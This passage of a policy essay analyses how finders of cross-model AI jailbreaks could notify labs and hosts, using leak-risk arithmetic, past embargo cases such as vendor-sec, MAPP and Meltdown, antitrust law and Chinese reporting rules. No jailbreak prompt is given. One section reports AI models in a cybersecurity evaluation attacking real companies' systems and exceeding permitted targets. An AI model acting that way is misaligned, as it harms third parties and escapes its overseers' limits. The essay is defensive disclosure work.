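Later additions therefore add less to the risk of a leak than earlier ones. Suppose six recipients are already on the list, and each new one has a 3% chance of leaking and would produce a fix worth 2 units.

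| Recipients added to the first six | Harm averted | Added cost of leaks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 24 | 28.8 | −4.8 |
| 24 | 48 | 48.8 | −0.8 |
| 40 | 80 | 66.3 | +13.7 |

Each of the first twelve additions to the list of six causes more harm than it prevents, and the reverse is true of each later addition. The list of eighteen is therefore worse than both the list of six and the list of forty-six. A finder who considered recipients one at a time would stop at six and miss the better list of forty-six, so it makes sense to compare whole lists as well.

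I wouldn't take this as much of an argument for very long lists, though.

The example assumes that the fortieth recipient is as useful as the first, whereas a sensible finder starts with those who can do the most. Once forty-six recipients have the prompt, the chance of a leak is also about 72%. An embargo this likely to leak protects very little, and the finder might do better to publish sooner. The example better shows that a dozen moderately helpful, moderately careless recipients can leave everyone worse off.

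The harm from a leak also depends on when it happens. If the finder plans to publish the prompt anyway, a leak the day before publication gives attackers only one extra day. If a recipient is equally likely to leak on any day, halving its notice halves both the chance of a leak and the average head start that a leak gives attackers, so the expected harm falls to about a quarter. Giving a recipient five days' notice instead of twenty cuts the expected harm to about a sixteenth. Shortening the notice helps less if the finder never intends to publish the working prompt, because a late leak then does nearly as much harm as an early one.

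### Where independence fails

Recipients often share a weak point. If they all read reports on one server, a single break-in exposes the prompt however careful they are. Suppose that server has a 5% chance of a break-in during the embargo, and each recipient separately has a 1% chance of leaking the prompt. The server raises the total risk from about 6% to 11% for six recipients, and from 26% to 30% for thirty. An insecure channel therefore adds more risk to a short list than to a long one.

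Recipients may also share a contractor or bug-tracking software. When their leaks tend to happen together, the simple formula overstates the chance of at least one leak. In the extreme case, thirty recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking, that could only leak together would carry a total risk of 1% rather than the 26% the formula gives.

Long lists can also make each member less careful, because a leaker is harder to identify among a hundred members than among three. In that case, p rises with the length of the list, and the formula understates the risk.

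### The break-in at vendor-sec

Before linux-distros, Linux distributors shared unpublished flaws on a private mailing list called vendor-sec. In March 2011 its moderator announced that someone had broken into the server that hosted it. In *Vendor-sec hosting and future of closed lists*, Meissner (2011) wrote that the break-in had probably happened on January 20 and that the intruder had likely used it to read the list's email. The administrators took about five weeks to notice the break-in.

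Meissner had disabled the backdoor but did not know how the intruder had got in, and advised people to stop sending embargoed reports to the list. The intruder read this announcement, broke in again and destroyed the server's installation. Meissner declared vendor-sec "dead and gone" about six hours after the first message.

Between 80 and 100 people received the list's email. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance of a leak would be around 60%, and Meissner considered leaks by members a constant possibility. But the intruder broke into the server, which was old and which its administrators no longer had time to keep secure. A list of six people on the same server would have been exposed too, so the case is better evidence for protecting the channel than for shortening the list.

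Meissner also questioned whether the list still did enough good. It still helped distributors release patches faster, but by less than it had five or ten years earlier. In terms of the rule, the list averted less harm than before but still carried the danger of a leak.

Meissner proposed, among other options, keeping the list and encrypting its messages. During the discussion of a replacement, Michael Gilbert warned that members' encryption keys would become lucrative targets. Meissner replied that Gilbert overestimated the value of the information, and Solar Designer (2011) agreed in *Re: Closed list*. Even if attackers care less than Gilbert feared, encryption moves much of the risk from one server to the members' own computers. The number of members then matters more, and the simple formula fits the risk better.

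### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products before patches come out, so they can prepare protections for their customers. It has had one confirmed leak and at least two suspected ones.

The confirmed leak happened in 2012. Microsoft had given members details of a serious Windows flaw under what Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) calls a strict non-disclosure agreement. Code demonstrating the flaw then appeared in public. According to SecurityWeek, the code contained markers used by Microsoft's security team, which suggested that the leak came from the programme. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announces the removal of Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, for breaking the agreement. A patch was available by the time Microsoft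 discussed the leaked code, so customers who had installed the patch were safe.

Microsoft gives some security firms early notice of flaws in its products. In 2021 it suspected that at least two of these firms had leaked flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

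The 2025 case concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, as Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), attackers were trying to exploit them as early as July 7. Microsoft released the first patches on July 8. Hackers later breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

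Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought a leak from MAPP had helped the attackers. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he says that members were told about the flaw two weeks before the patch and that attacks began the day before the patch. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on July 25 that Microsoft was investigating whether there had been a leak. On August 20 a company spokesperson gave no findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". By then Microsoft had reduced what some Chinese members received, but it declined to tell Reuters how far the investigation had got. It does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

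The timing is suspicious, but other explanations are plausible. Researchers had discovered the flaw in May, so people outside MAPP had known about it for weeks, and attackers could also have found it themselves. Attackers got around the July 8 patches almost immediately, perhaps by studying them. So a leak might explain the first attempts but not most of the later breaches.

These cases give a very rough idea of how often a large list leaks. Microsoft released about 160 monthly sets of patches between the 2012 leak and the SharePoint attacks. Even if both suspected leaks were real, the whole programme leaked only three times, or slightly under 2% of the time per monthly release. MAPP had at least a dozen members in China alone, so the average chance per member was below 0.2%, far less than the 1% and 3% in the illustrations.

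That average is probably too low for a dangerous jailbreak. It leaves out leaks that nobody noticed and includes many flaws that no spy or criminal would have bothered to steal. All three cases involved serious flaws in very widely used products. A finder with a minor jailbreak could reasonably assume that recipients rarely leak, but one whose jailbreak unlocks the strongest models' hacking abilities should assume a much higher rate.

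There is less evidence about leaks of jailbreaks. CERT/CC mentioned no leak during the 50 days of its 2025 case, but it considered those two jailbreaks low in severity, so nobody had much reason to steal them. Leaks are also hard to recognise, because if a stranger posts a similar prompt during an embargo, the finder may be unable to tell whether someone leaked the jailbreak or the stranger found it independently.

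### Staged notice

Staged notice lets a finder warn many recipients while trusting only a few with the full prompt. Microsoft does something similar for software flaws through MAPP, which has four tiers under rules published in 2026. Members of the lowest tier get general information six hours before the monthly patches. The second tier gets guidance 24 hours ahead and the third gets it five days ahead. The top tier is a few invited partners who help Microsoft test the guidance.

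Members must build their own protections from what they receive and report afterwards which flaws they covered. Microsoft can suspend members that do not meet these conditions, which removes those that add risk without protecting anyone.

The finder of a jailbreak would first send the full prompt only to developers that need it to build a fix. Everyone else would get a warning that names the affected model, the kind of harm and the publication date, but not the method.

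Companies that run their own filters can get the prompt late in the embargo, once the first group has a defence that works. If a recipient can't store a dangerous prompt safely, the finder or a coordinator could run the tests and report only how many attempts got through. The prompt might remain in the recipient's logs, but far fewer people would see it than if it were emailed.

The finder can also give each recipient slightly different wording, which could identify who leaked a copy. In 2012 the markers showed that the code had come through Microsoft, but they couldn't identify which member leaked it because every member's copy had the same markers. The finder would have to check that each version still works, because small changes can stop a jailbreak from succeeding.

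Marked copies can also help detect a leak before the jailbreak becomes public if it works on a closed model, because the developer can search its traffic for each version. If the wording sent to one host turns up in an unknown customer's account, the finder can warn everyone else. A careful thief would reword the prompt first, so finding no match is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

Staged notice greatly reduces the risk of a leak from the list of thirty. Suppose six recipients get the prompt on the first day, as before. Of the other twenty-four, eight run their own filters and get the prompt only for the last quarter of the embargo, which cuts each one's chance of leaking it from 3% to 0.75%. The other sixteen get only a warning. Suppose one leaked warning in ten reveals enough for someone to rebuild the technique, so each of the sixteen adds a 0.3% risk. These figures are also illustrations.

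| Group | What each recipient gets | Chance of a leak per recipient | Chance of a leak from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| six developers | full prompt on the first day | 1% | 5.9% |
| eight companies with their own filters | full prompt for the last quarter | 0.75% | 5.8% |
| sixteen other recipients | warning without the prompt | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| all thirty | staged notice | | about 16% |

Sending everyone the prompt on the first day carries a 55% risk of a leak. Staged notice cuts that to about 16% without leaving anyone out. If one of the eight did leak the prompt, attackers would also get a head start of at most a quarter of the embargo.

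Most of the benefit disappears if the warning gives away the method. If a leaked warning were as useful to attackers as the prompt, the risk from each of the sixteen would return to 3%, and the total risk would rise to about 46%. The finder should therefore ask someone who doesn't know the method to try to guess it from the warning.

Some recipients will build worse defences because they get less information or get it later. Holding back the prompt makes sense when it reduces the expected harm from a leak by more than it reduces the value of the fix. A host that will simply install someone else's filter hardly needs the prompt. A developer that has to train its own classifier could lose weeks without it, so it should get the prompt on the first day if its model can do serious harm.

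### One publication date for everyone

All recipients should work towards the same publication date, however much notice each one gets. In 2026, four labs that had the same security problem spread their public disclosures over seven weeks.

The problem was a faulty test environment at Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for the labs. Although this was not a jailbreak, the labs still had to decide when to disclose it. Irregular had asked models to break into a fictional company on a simulated network. By mistake, the test machines could reach the internet, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. As a result, some models attacked real systems.

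| Lab | When it learned of the problem | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | found it by July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | late July, according to Irregular | August 5 or 6 |
| Google | late July, according to Irregular | September 18 |

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Irregular on July 27 and published three days later. OpenAI (2026) heard from Irregular on July 29 and published the following week.

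A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 5, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident after The Information broke the story on August 6. Google confirmed its incidents only after a report in The Wall Street Journal (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The four companies had no agreed date for disclosure, so journalists influenced when at least one of them spoke.

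Irregular published its own explanation, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August. The company says it waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment for about five more weeks.

The staggered announcements made the problem hard to understand. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that news coverage had treated it as a string of separate breakouts. Irregular described a single underlying issue, but in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular never gave a total number of incidents, and Anthropic alone had described three.

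Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement, so attackers gained nothing from the delay. But if the first lab to fix a cross-model jailbreak described the technique, attackers could use it against the other three labs for up to seven weeks. This can happen with only four recipients, so a short list needs an agreed date as much as a long one does.

Waiting for a common date also has a drawback. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had announced a separate incident on July 21, in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had spent two months agreeing on a date with other companies, Anthropic would probably have found its own incidents later. The date should therefore be close, and it shouldn't delay contact with people the flaw has already harmed. Before publishing, Anthropic notified the organisations its models had broken into, although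 it could not reach one of them at first.

The UK AI Security Institute handled a similar problem in its own tests more quickly. On August 3 it told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI published the next day and linked to the institute's account. This shows that a tester and a lab can publish together without a long delay, although coordinating two labs is easier than coordinating four.

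The finder of a jailbreak can put the publication date in the first message to every recipient. Each company can switch on its defence as soon as it is ready, provided it doesn't describe the technique before that date. The message should also explain what happens if the prompt leaks, since embargoes sometimes end early, as the one on the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre did in January 2018. After a leak, the finder could send the full details to all the affected companies on the same day, including those that had received only a warning. Those companies have had the least time to prepare, and attackers may already have the prompt.

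## Whether a short list favours established companies

Only the companies warned before publication get a head start, even when all companies face the same publication date. If people who find jailbreaks keep warning the same few large companies, those companies may gain an advantage over smaller competitors. How much this should worry anyone else depends on how much the head start helps and which companies it helps.

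### What early notice gives a company

The main benefit of early warning is time to block the jailbreak before publication, which directly protects the public from misuse even if the lab also profits. The lab may well profit, because on publication day it can tell business customers that its model already resists the jailbreak, while a competitor that heard that morning can't. The sensible response is to warn more of the companies that can use the time. Warning no one would be fairer but would leave more models exposed.

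Early notice also spares a company some embarrassment by letting it prepare a statement. This mostly helps the company, though its customers may get accurate advice sooner. It also shields a careless developer from some of the pressure of publicity. A finder shouldn't add a company to the list just so that its press office can prepare.

Jailbreak prompts are also useful training data. Developers who receive them can build better classifiers, which protects the public, but those developers' advantage grows with each case. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, and the Forum has used the exchange to develop datasets for testing how models handle risky questions about biology and hacking. A new company outside the group has to collect its own examples. A second round of notice before publication would narrow this gap.

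A report that lists every vulnerable model tells a company about its rivals' weaknesses, which helps only that company and could be used by its sales team. The finder can send each company only its own results, but anyone with a working cross-model prompt can try it on other services in minutes. The Forum's members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, and a finder could ask recipients for a similar promise.

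Such a promise might stop a lab from testing competitors' models to see who else needs a warning, but a coordinator or a government testing institute, which has no product to sell, could run those tests instead.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The best-known dispute over a short list concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in computer processors. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, which a malicious program could use to work out another program's passwords or other secrets. Cloud companies had particular reason to worry because they run many customers' programs on the same machine.

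Researchers at Google, several universities and private companies found the flaws independently, according to SecurityWeek. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, warned Intel and others in June 2017. It normally publishes after 90 days. This time, after consulting the companies developing fixes, it agreed to wait until January 9, 2018.

Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that a core group of companies then worked on the fixes. Intel said it next gave certain customers, including computer makers and cloud companies, the information they needed to install the fixes, on condition that they kept it confidential until January 9.

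Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote that fewer than ten companies had taken part in the original June disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown, as Defense Daily reported. According to The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws*, the committee sent its questions about the embargo to Intel, AMD, Arm and Apple, and to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run the largest clouds.

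Smaller clouds such as Scaleway and Packet learned of the flaws when the public did, and shared what they could find out. The security team of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December. The developers of OpenBSD, a related system, got no warning, and its founder, Theo de Raadt, called the process "selective disclosure". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that the volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were also left out.

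The embargo ended six days early, on January 3. Operating-system developers had been preparing patches, and outside experts worked out that these addressed a serious processor flaw, so the companies brought publication forward. Intel called this a leak, but it could have happened without any recipient breaking a promise, because outsiders could see the work on the patches.

Even companies with months of notice released faulty patches. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Manion told a Senate committee that an Intel update had made computers unstable and that Microsoft's first fix for Windows 7 had accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. Companies that started work on January 3 had to choose quickly between installing patches like these and leaving their customers exposed.

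The House committee asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told the government's cyber emergency team, and whether they had considered the effect on other technology firms and on sectors such as healthcare and energy. Intel replied that telling more technology companies would probably not have produced fixes any faster and would have made a leak more likely. It described no study of how the embargo affected the companies outside it. Its reply is also hard to reconcile with its own account that it told some cloud companies because it needed their help to test and install the fixes. Smaller cloud companies had to do the same work for their own customers.

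In February 2018 senators wrote to twelve companies. Only IBM reported contacting the US government before publication, and none had asked CERT/CC to coordinate, according to MeriTalk. Intel declined to testify at a Senate hearing that July. After the hearing, the committee's chairman, John Thune, told reporters that the late and missing notifications were "a big mistake", according to CyberScoop. Senators were also unhappy that the Chinese company Huawei had known before the public did.

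Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, was more forgiving. He judged the process reasonably successful, but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak and could have told more vendors without departing from normal practice. CERT/CC itself usually warns a wider group, and Manion knew of only a few leaks by the organisations it had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Most of the flaws in those cases were far less valuable to attackers than Meltdown, so the record is weak evidence about the most dangerous jailbreaks, but it does weaken Intel's case for leaving out companies that had work to do. Manion also thought a wider list needs a shorter embargo, and that a case this large was unlikely to stay secret for six months.

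### How far the comparison applies to jailbreaks

Meltdown and Spectre resemble a cross-model jailbreak in that many competitors had the same weakness, and a few of them learned about it long before the rest. In both cases, a company with thousands of customers to protect can still be too small for the finder to notice.

An excluded cloud company could at least install the patches that Intel and Microsoft had spent months preparing. A developer that hears late about a jailbreak may have to build its own defence from scratch, so exclusion can harm it more. However, a full fix for most of the processor flaws required new chips, which made a long embargo easier to justify. A well-staffed lab can often block a jailbreak within weeks, so smaller companies needn't wait half a year to be told.

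A jailbreak also harms a provider's business less directly than Meltdown did, because the victims often aren't the provider's customers. A cloud company that heard late about Meltdown was exposing its own customers to theft, which gave them a good reason to move to Amazon or Google. An AI provider could still lose business if it gets a reputation for being easy to misuse.

A lab can keep a new classifier on its own servers, where outsiders can't study it as they could the Meltdown patches. But if developers of open-weight models publish a classifier during the embargo, it could give the technique away.

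### When the finder is also a competitor

When Google found Meltdown and Spectre, it was selling cloud services in competition with companies it didn't warn. There is no sign that Project Zero chose whom to warn to help Google's cloud business, and Google's direct competitors Microsoft and Amazon were part of the embargo. But Google extended the deadline after consulting the companies already developing fixes. The companies outside the embargo had no chance to object that longer secrecy would put them further behind.

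The same conflict arises whenever an AI company finds a cross-model jailbreak. Microsoft sells access to other developers' models as well as its own, and Amazon, whose researchers reported the problem with Fable 5, both sells that model and develops competing ones. Such a company could warn a rival late, overstate a flaw in the rival's model, or publish as soon as its own defence is ready. It could do any of these without bad intentions, because its staff know more about their own model's needs than about anyone else's.

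Keeping competitors out of this work would still be a mistake. Large labs have the money and skill to find serious jailbreaks, and they can warn other developers before publishing, as Microsoft did when it warned six of them about Skeleton Key. They can reduce their conflict of interest with simple rules.

A lab that finds a cross-model jailbreak should treat its own safeguards team as one of the recipients and record when that team got the prompt. It can protect its own users immediately, since delaying that fix would help nobody. But it should warn equally exposed competitors on the same day, or explain why it didn't, and it shouldn't advertise that its own models resist the jailbreak before the common publication date. Publishing the notification dates afterwards, as CERT/CC did in 2025, would let outsiders see whether one competitor had 50 days' notice and another 17. If the finder and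 a recipient disagree about severity or timing, a coordinator with no model of its own could decide.

Independent finders can have conflicts of interest too. Someone hoping for a bounty or a contract from a large lab has a reason to favour that lab, and should tell the coordinator about it.

### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals that raise prices, hold back products or shut out other companies. An independent researcher who warns five developers doesn't compete with any of them, so the law matters mainly when labs share reports with one another.

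In April 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In its announcement, the FTC distinguished technical material, such as incident reports and the signatures of known attacks, from prices, output and business plans. It also cited a letter from 2000 in which the Department of Justice said it did not intend to challenge an electricity research institute's plan to exchange information about attacks in real time. The plan barred participants from discussing prices, purchasing or future products.

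A jailbreak report fits this model well if it contains the prompt, the affected versions, success rates and possible defences. Labs would take a greater legal risk if they also discussed release dates or customers, or agreed to delay a product.

The 2014 statement appears to remain in force, since the FTC's announcement carries no notice of withdrawal, but its basis is weaker than it was. It drew on the agencies' 2000 general guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, a note from the law firm Wiley. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on possible new guidance, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) shows that they were still working on it in July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank,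 has asked them to include explicit protection for companies that cooperate on AI safety and cybersecurity.

A separate argument about antitrust law has made the subject more sensitive. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could agree to slow AI development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that, in his personal opinion, companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for such a slowdown, though several wanted guidance or prompt answers to companies that ask in advance whether a plan is legal.

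Exchanging jailbreaks is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it improves the participants' products and leaves them free to compete. Labs that want more certainty could ask the Department of Justice for a letter like the one from 2000, but limited to jailbreak reports.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection where it applies. It exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange certain information to deal with a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts. It covers threats to computer systems and the data on them, so a jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files probably qualifies. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may not, because the harm happens outside the computer system.

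The Act may also lapse soon, since a stopgap measure keeps its protections in place only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Industry groups want an extension through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). If the Act lapses, companies could still rely on the reasoning in the 2014 statement of enforcement policy, but that statement doesn't stop a private company from suing.

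European law draws a similar line between technical and commercial information. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity encourages companies to share information about vulnerabilities, as long as they respect competition rules. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission warns that when some companies exchange commercially sensitive information, those left out can be put at a serious disadvantage. This warning bears directly on short lists. A jailbreak prompt isn't obviously commercial information, but a ranking of rivals' weaknesses might be.

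In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, over rules that helped members keep their local competitors out of the agency. A group that shares jailbreaks would face less legal risk if its members couldn't veto a rival that met the published conditions for joining.

### Inherited fixes and open criteria

Defenders of short lists can reply that many small companies don't need their own warning. A tutoring service built on a closed model gets the developer's new classifier automatically, so telling it about the jailbreak early would do little except increase the risk of a leak. Most companies that sell AI products are probably in this position.

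But a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers gets no protection automatically, and neither does the thirty-person API provider in the invented example. The provider could protect its users by renting a filter from a supplier that had received a warning, but it might have to pay a larger competitor such as Microsoft. The companies with the best case for early notice therefore tend to be small ones that run their own models, and these are also the most likely to compete with the large labs.

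A list can stay short without favouring established companies if the finder chooses recipients by what they can do. As a starting point, Manion's testimony suggests first warning those who can remove or greatly reduce the flaw, then companies whose products depend on that work, and then, in rare cases, major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure. However, the word "major" makes size a criterion again. For Meltdown, Manion's examples of major providers were the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose smaller competitors felt cheated.

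For a jailbreak, the finder could send the working prompt to any company that meets four conditions:

1. The jailbreak works on a model or service that the company controls. The finder or a coordinator has tested this.
2. The company's fix would prevent real harm, because its model gives attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere or because its own users are at risk.
3. The company can do something with the prompt before publication, such as training a classifier or updating a filter.
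4. It names the people who will see the prompt and agrees to the publication date and to defensive use only.

A company's place on the list shouldn't depend on revenue, membership of the Frontier Model Forum, a business relationship with the finder or a long record of past fixes. The linux-distros list reasonably requires a year of public security updates, but few young AI companies could show anything comparable for jailbreaks, so a similar rule would mostly favour companies that started earlier. Even a small company can easily name two engineers and provide a secure address.

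Companies that fail only the third or fourth condition can still get a warning that leaves out the prompt. The finder should tell them which condition they failed so they can fix it. Publishing the conditions before anyone finds a particular jailbreak would make it harder to change them to favour a friend.

Suppose the jailbreak in the invented example helps with phishing on all five models, and five of the twelve hosts run their own filters. The table applies the conditions on technical grounds alone, but the Chinese lab's duties to its government may call for a different answer.

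| Company | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| two frontier labs | full prompt | both can train classifiers and handle reports securely |
| thirty-person API provider | warning at first | it has no secure contact and no classifier to train |
| open-weight developer | full prompt | it can protect its own service and prepare a classifier for hosts |
| Chinese lab | full prompt | it controls its own service and can block the jailbreak there |
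| five hosts with filters | full prompt, once they name a contact | each can update its own filter |
| seven other hosts | warning | they can choose a filter without seeing the prompt |

Nine companies would get the prompt, though not necessarily on the same day. If only the two frontier models could give dangerous help, the second condition would cut the list to two. The same two companies might have been on a list drawn up by their friends, but an excluded developer could now check the reason for its exclusion and challenge it by showing that its model was just as capable. The API provider could earn a place in the phishing case too, but it would have to name an engineer, set up a secure address and install a filter that it can adjust itself, which might take a week or two.

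## Foreign developers and governments as recipients

The Chinese lab in the invented example can block the jailbreak for everyone who uses its service, so on technical grounds it belongs near the top of the notification list. But Chinese law may require the lab to pass the warning to the state. A report about an American model can also reach a government. In June 2026, senior US officials learned of a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 and acted against the model about two weeks before Anthropic had a new defence ready.

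### The case for telling Chinese labs

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release many of their models with open weights, and companies around the world run them. A jailbreak of one of these models can therefore harm people who have never used a Chinese service. The finder can warn companies outside China without involving the lab, but only the lab can protect its own chatbot or train the next release to resist the technique.

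At least one foreign developer, DeepSeek, reads jailbreak reports. In CERT/CC's 2025 case, which covered two jailbreaks, DeepSeek was the only company whose reply CERT/CC published, and there is no sign that it leaked either one.

Chinese and American models may also share weaknesses because some Chinese labs have trained on American models' answers. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to collect Claude's output. Jailbreaks transfer more easily between models when one has been trained to imitate the other, so a finder who breaks Claude has some reason to try the same prompt on these labs' models.

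American labs treat this copying as an attack, so they are unlikely to volunteer warnings to the companies responsible. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum to help them detect it. Just Security recounts that OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. An independent finder needn't take sides in this dispute, and a lab that copies a competitor's model may still want to protect its own users.

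### China's 2021 reporting rules

The main argument against telling a Chinese lab comes from rules that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021 and that took effect that September. Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* describes the different duties the rules impose on different groups.

| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| providers of hardware or software products | check and fix the flaw; file it with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days; tell downstream users if they need to act |
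| network operators | check and fix the flaw promptly |
| people who find, collect or publish flaws | wait for a fix before publishing, unless the provider and the authorities take part in an early release; give unpublished details to nobody abroad except the product's provider |
| everyone else | no duty to report, but the rules encourage them to tell the provider and the state |

The rules apply to organisations inside China. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret them as covering any company that does business there. A finder who worries only about Chinese labs could therefore overlook an American company that operates in China.

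According to a translation by The Stack, a filing must include the product's name and version, the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how widely it applies. A lab could probably meet these requirements without including a jailbreak prompt. But if the technique is simple, describing its technical features may be enough for someone to rebuild it.

The rules also restrict finders in China. A researcher in Shanghai who jailbreaks models from OpenAI and Mistral could presumably tell each company about its own model. If the rules cover jailbreaks, the researcher could not give unpublished details to CERT/CC, because it is a foreign organisation that made neither product. That would rule out the most convenient way to warn many companies at once.

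### Whether a jailbreak counts

The rules predate ChatGPT and concern security vulnerabilities in "network products", so it is unclear whether they cover jailbreaks. A model that people download is plausibly a software product, but one that runs only on the lab's servers looks more like a service. The draft in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) covered providers of services as well as products, but the final version names only product providers and network operators.

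A lab that runs its own model would still be a network operator, and lawyers give different accounts of what operators must do. Duan and Xie list no duty for operators to report flaws to the ministry. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, operators must report them within two days, as product providers must.

A jailbreak may not be a vulnerability in the usual sense either. In software security, the word normally means a weakness that lets someone read or change data without permission, or stop a system from working. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* uses a similar definition to argue against listing models' weaknesses in the main public catalogue of software flaws. By that standard, a prompt that makes a chatbot write phishing emails wouldn't count, but one that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files probably would.

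DeepSeek drew a similar distinction when it told CERT/CC that the finding was only a traditional jailbreak. A company that takes this view can reasonably argue that it needn't file anything. However, DeepSeek didn't mention the rules, and it may have told the ministry anyway. In 2023 the ministry's platform had separate databases for network products, industrial control systems, domestic technology used by government, connected vehicles and mobile apps, according to Cary and Del Rosso, but none for AI models.

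A lab that is unsure whether to report has good reason to do so. A provider that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the person in charge can be fined separately. In 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not reported Log4Shell to the ministry, even though the flaw was in someone else's software. A serious jailbreak sent to a Chinese lab could therefore reach the ministry within two days.

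### What the Chinese state would gain

The ministry has to share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the reports can then go to CNCERT/CC's partners, including a company that has worked for the Chinese military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

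There is some evidence that Chinese intelligence has used reported software flaws for hacking. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was delaying publication of serious flaws in a database it ran so that hackers could use them. Microsoft later thought the 2021 rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws, but it had less than a year of data. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the reports could also help defenders, because security companies with access to them could start detecting attacks before a patch exists.

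A jailbreak of a Chinese open-weight model would be little use to the Chinese state, which can already run the model with its safeguards removed. The danger is that the same prompt may also work on a stronger American model. Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, but the accounts Toner describes show that a determined organisation can get around such a ban. State hackers can also look for jailbreaks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal ones within hours, so an intercepted report might save a skilled team no more than a few days' work. It would save them more if the jailbreak were unusually hard to find.

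The finder can reduce this danger by waiting to tell the Chinese lab until the strongest models can block the prompt. A duty to report makes a leak likely (a high p in the earlier formula, p·S·L), so the finder has to reduce the harm a leak would do (L).

Suppose p is 0.8 and S, the chance that the prompt would otherwise stay secret, is 0.94. While the American models are still vulnerable, the state's use of the prompt would do 40 units of harm, so telling the Chinese lab adds about 30 units of expected harm. Once those models block the prompt, the state's use would do 2 units of harm, and telling the lab adds about 1.5. If early notice would let the Chinese lab prevent 5 units of harm and late notice 3, the finder should wait until the American models block the prompt. These numbers are illustrative, and a reworded prompt might still get past the American labs' defences.

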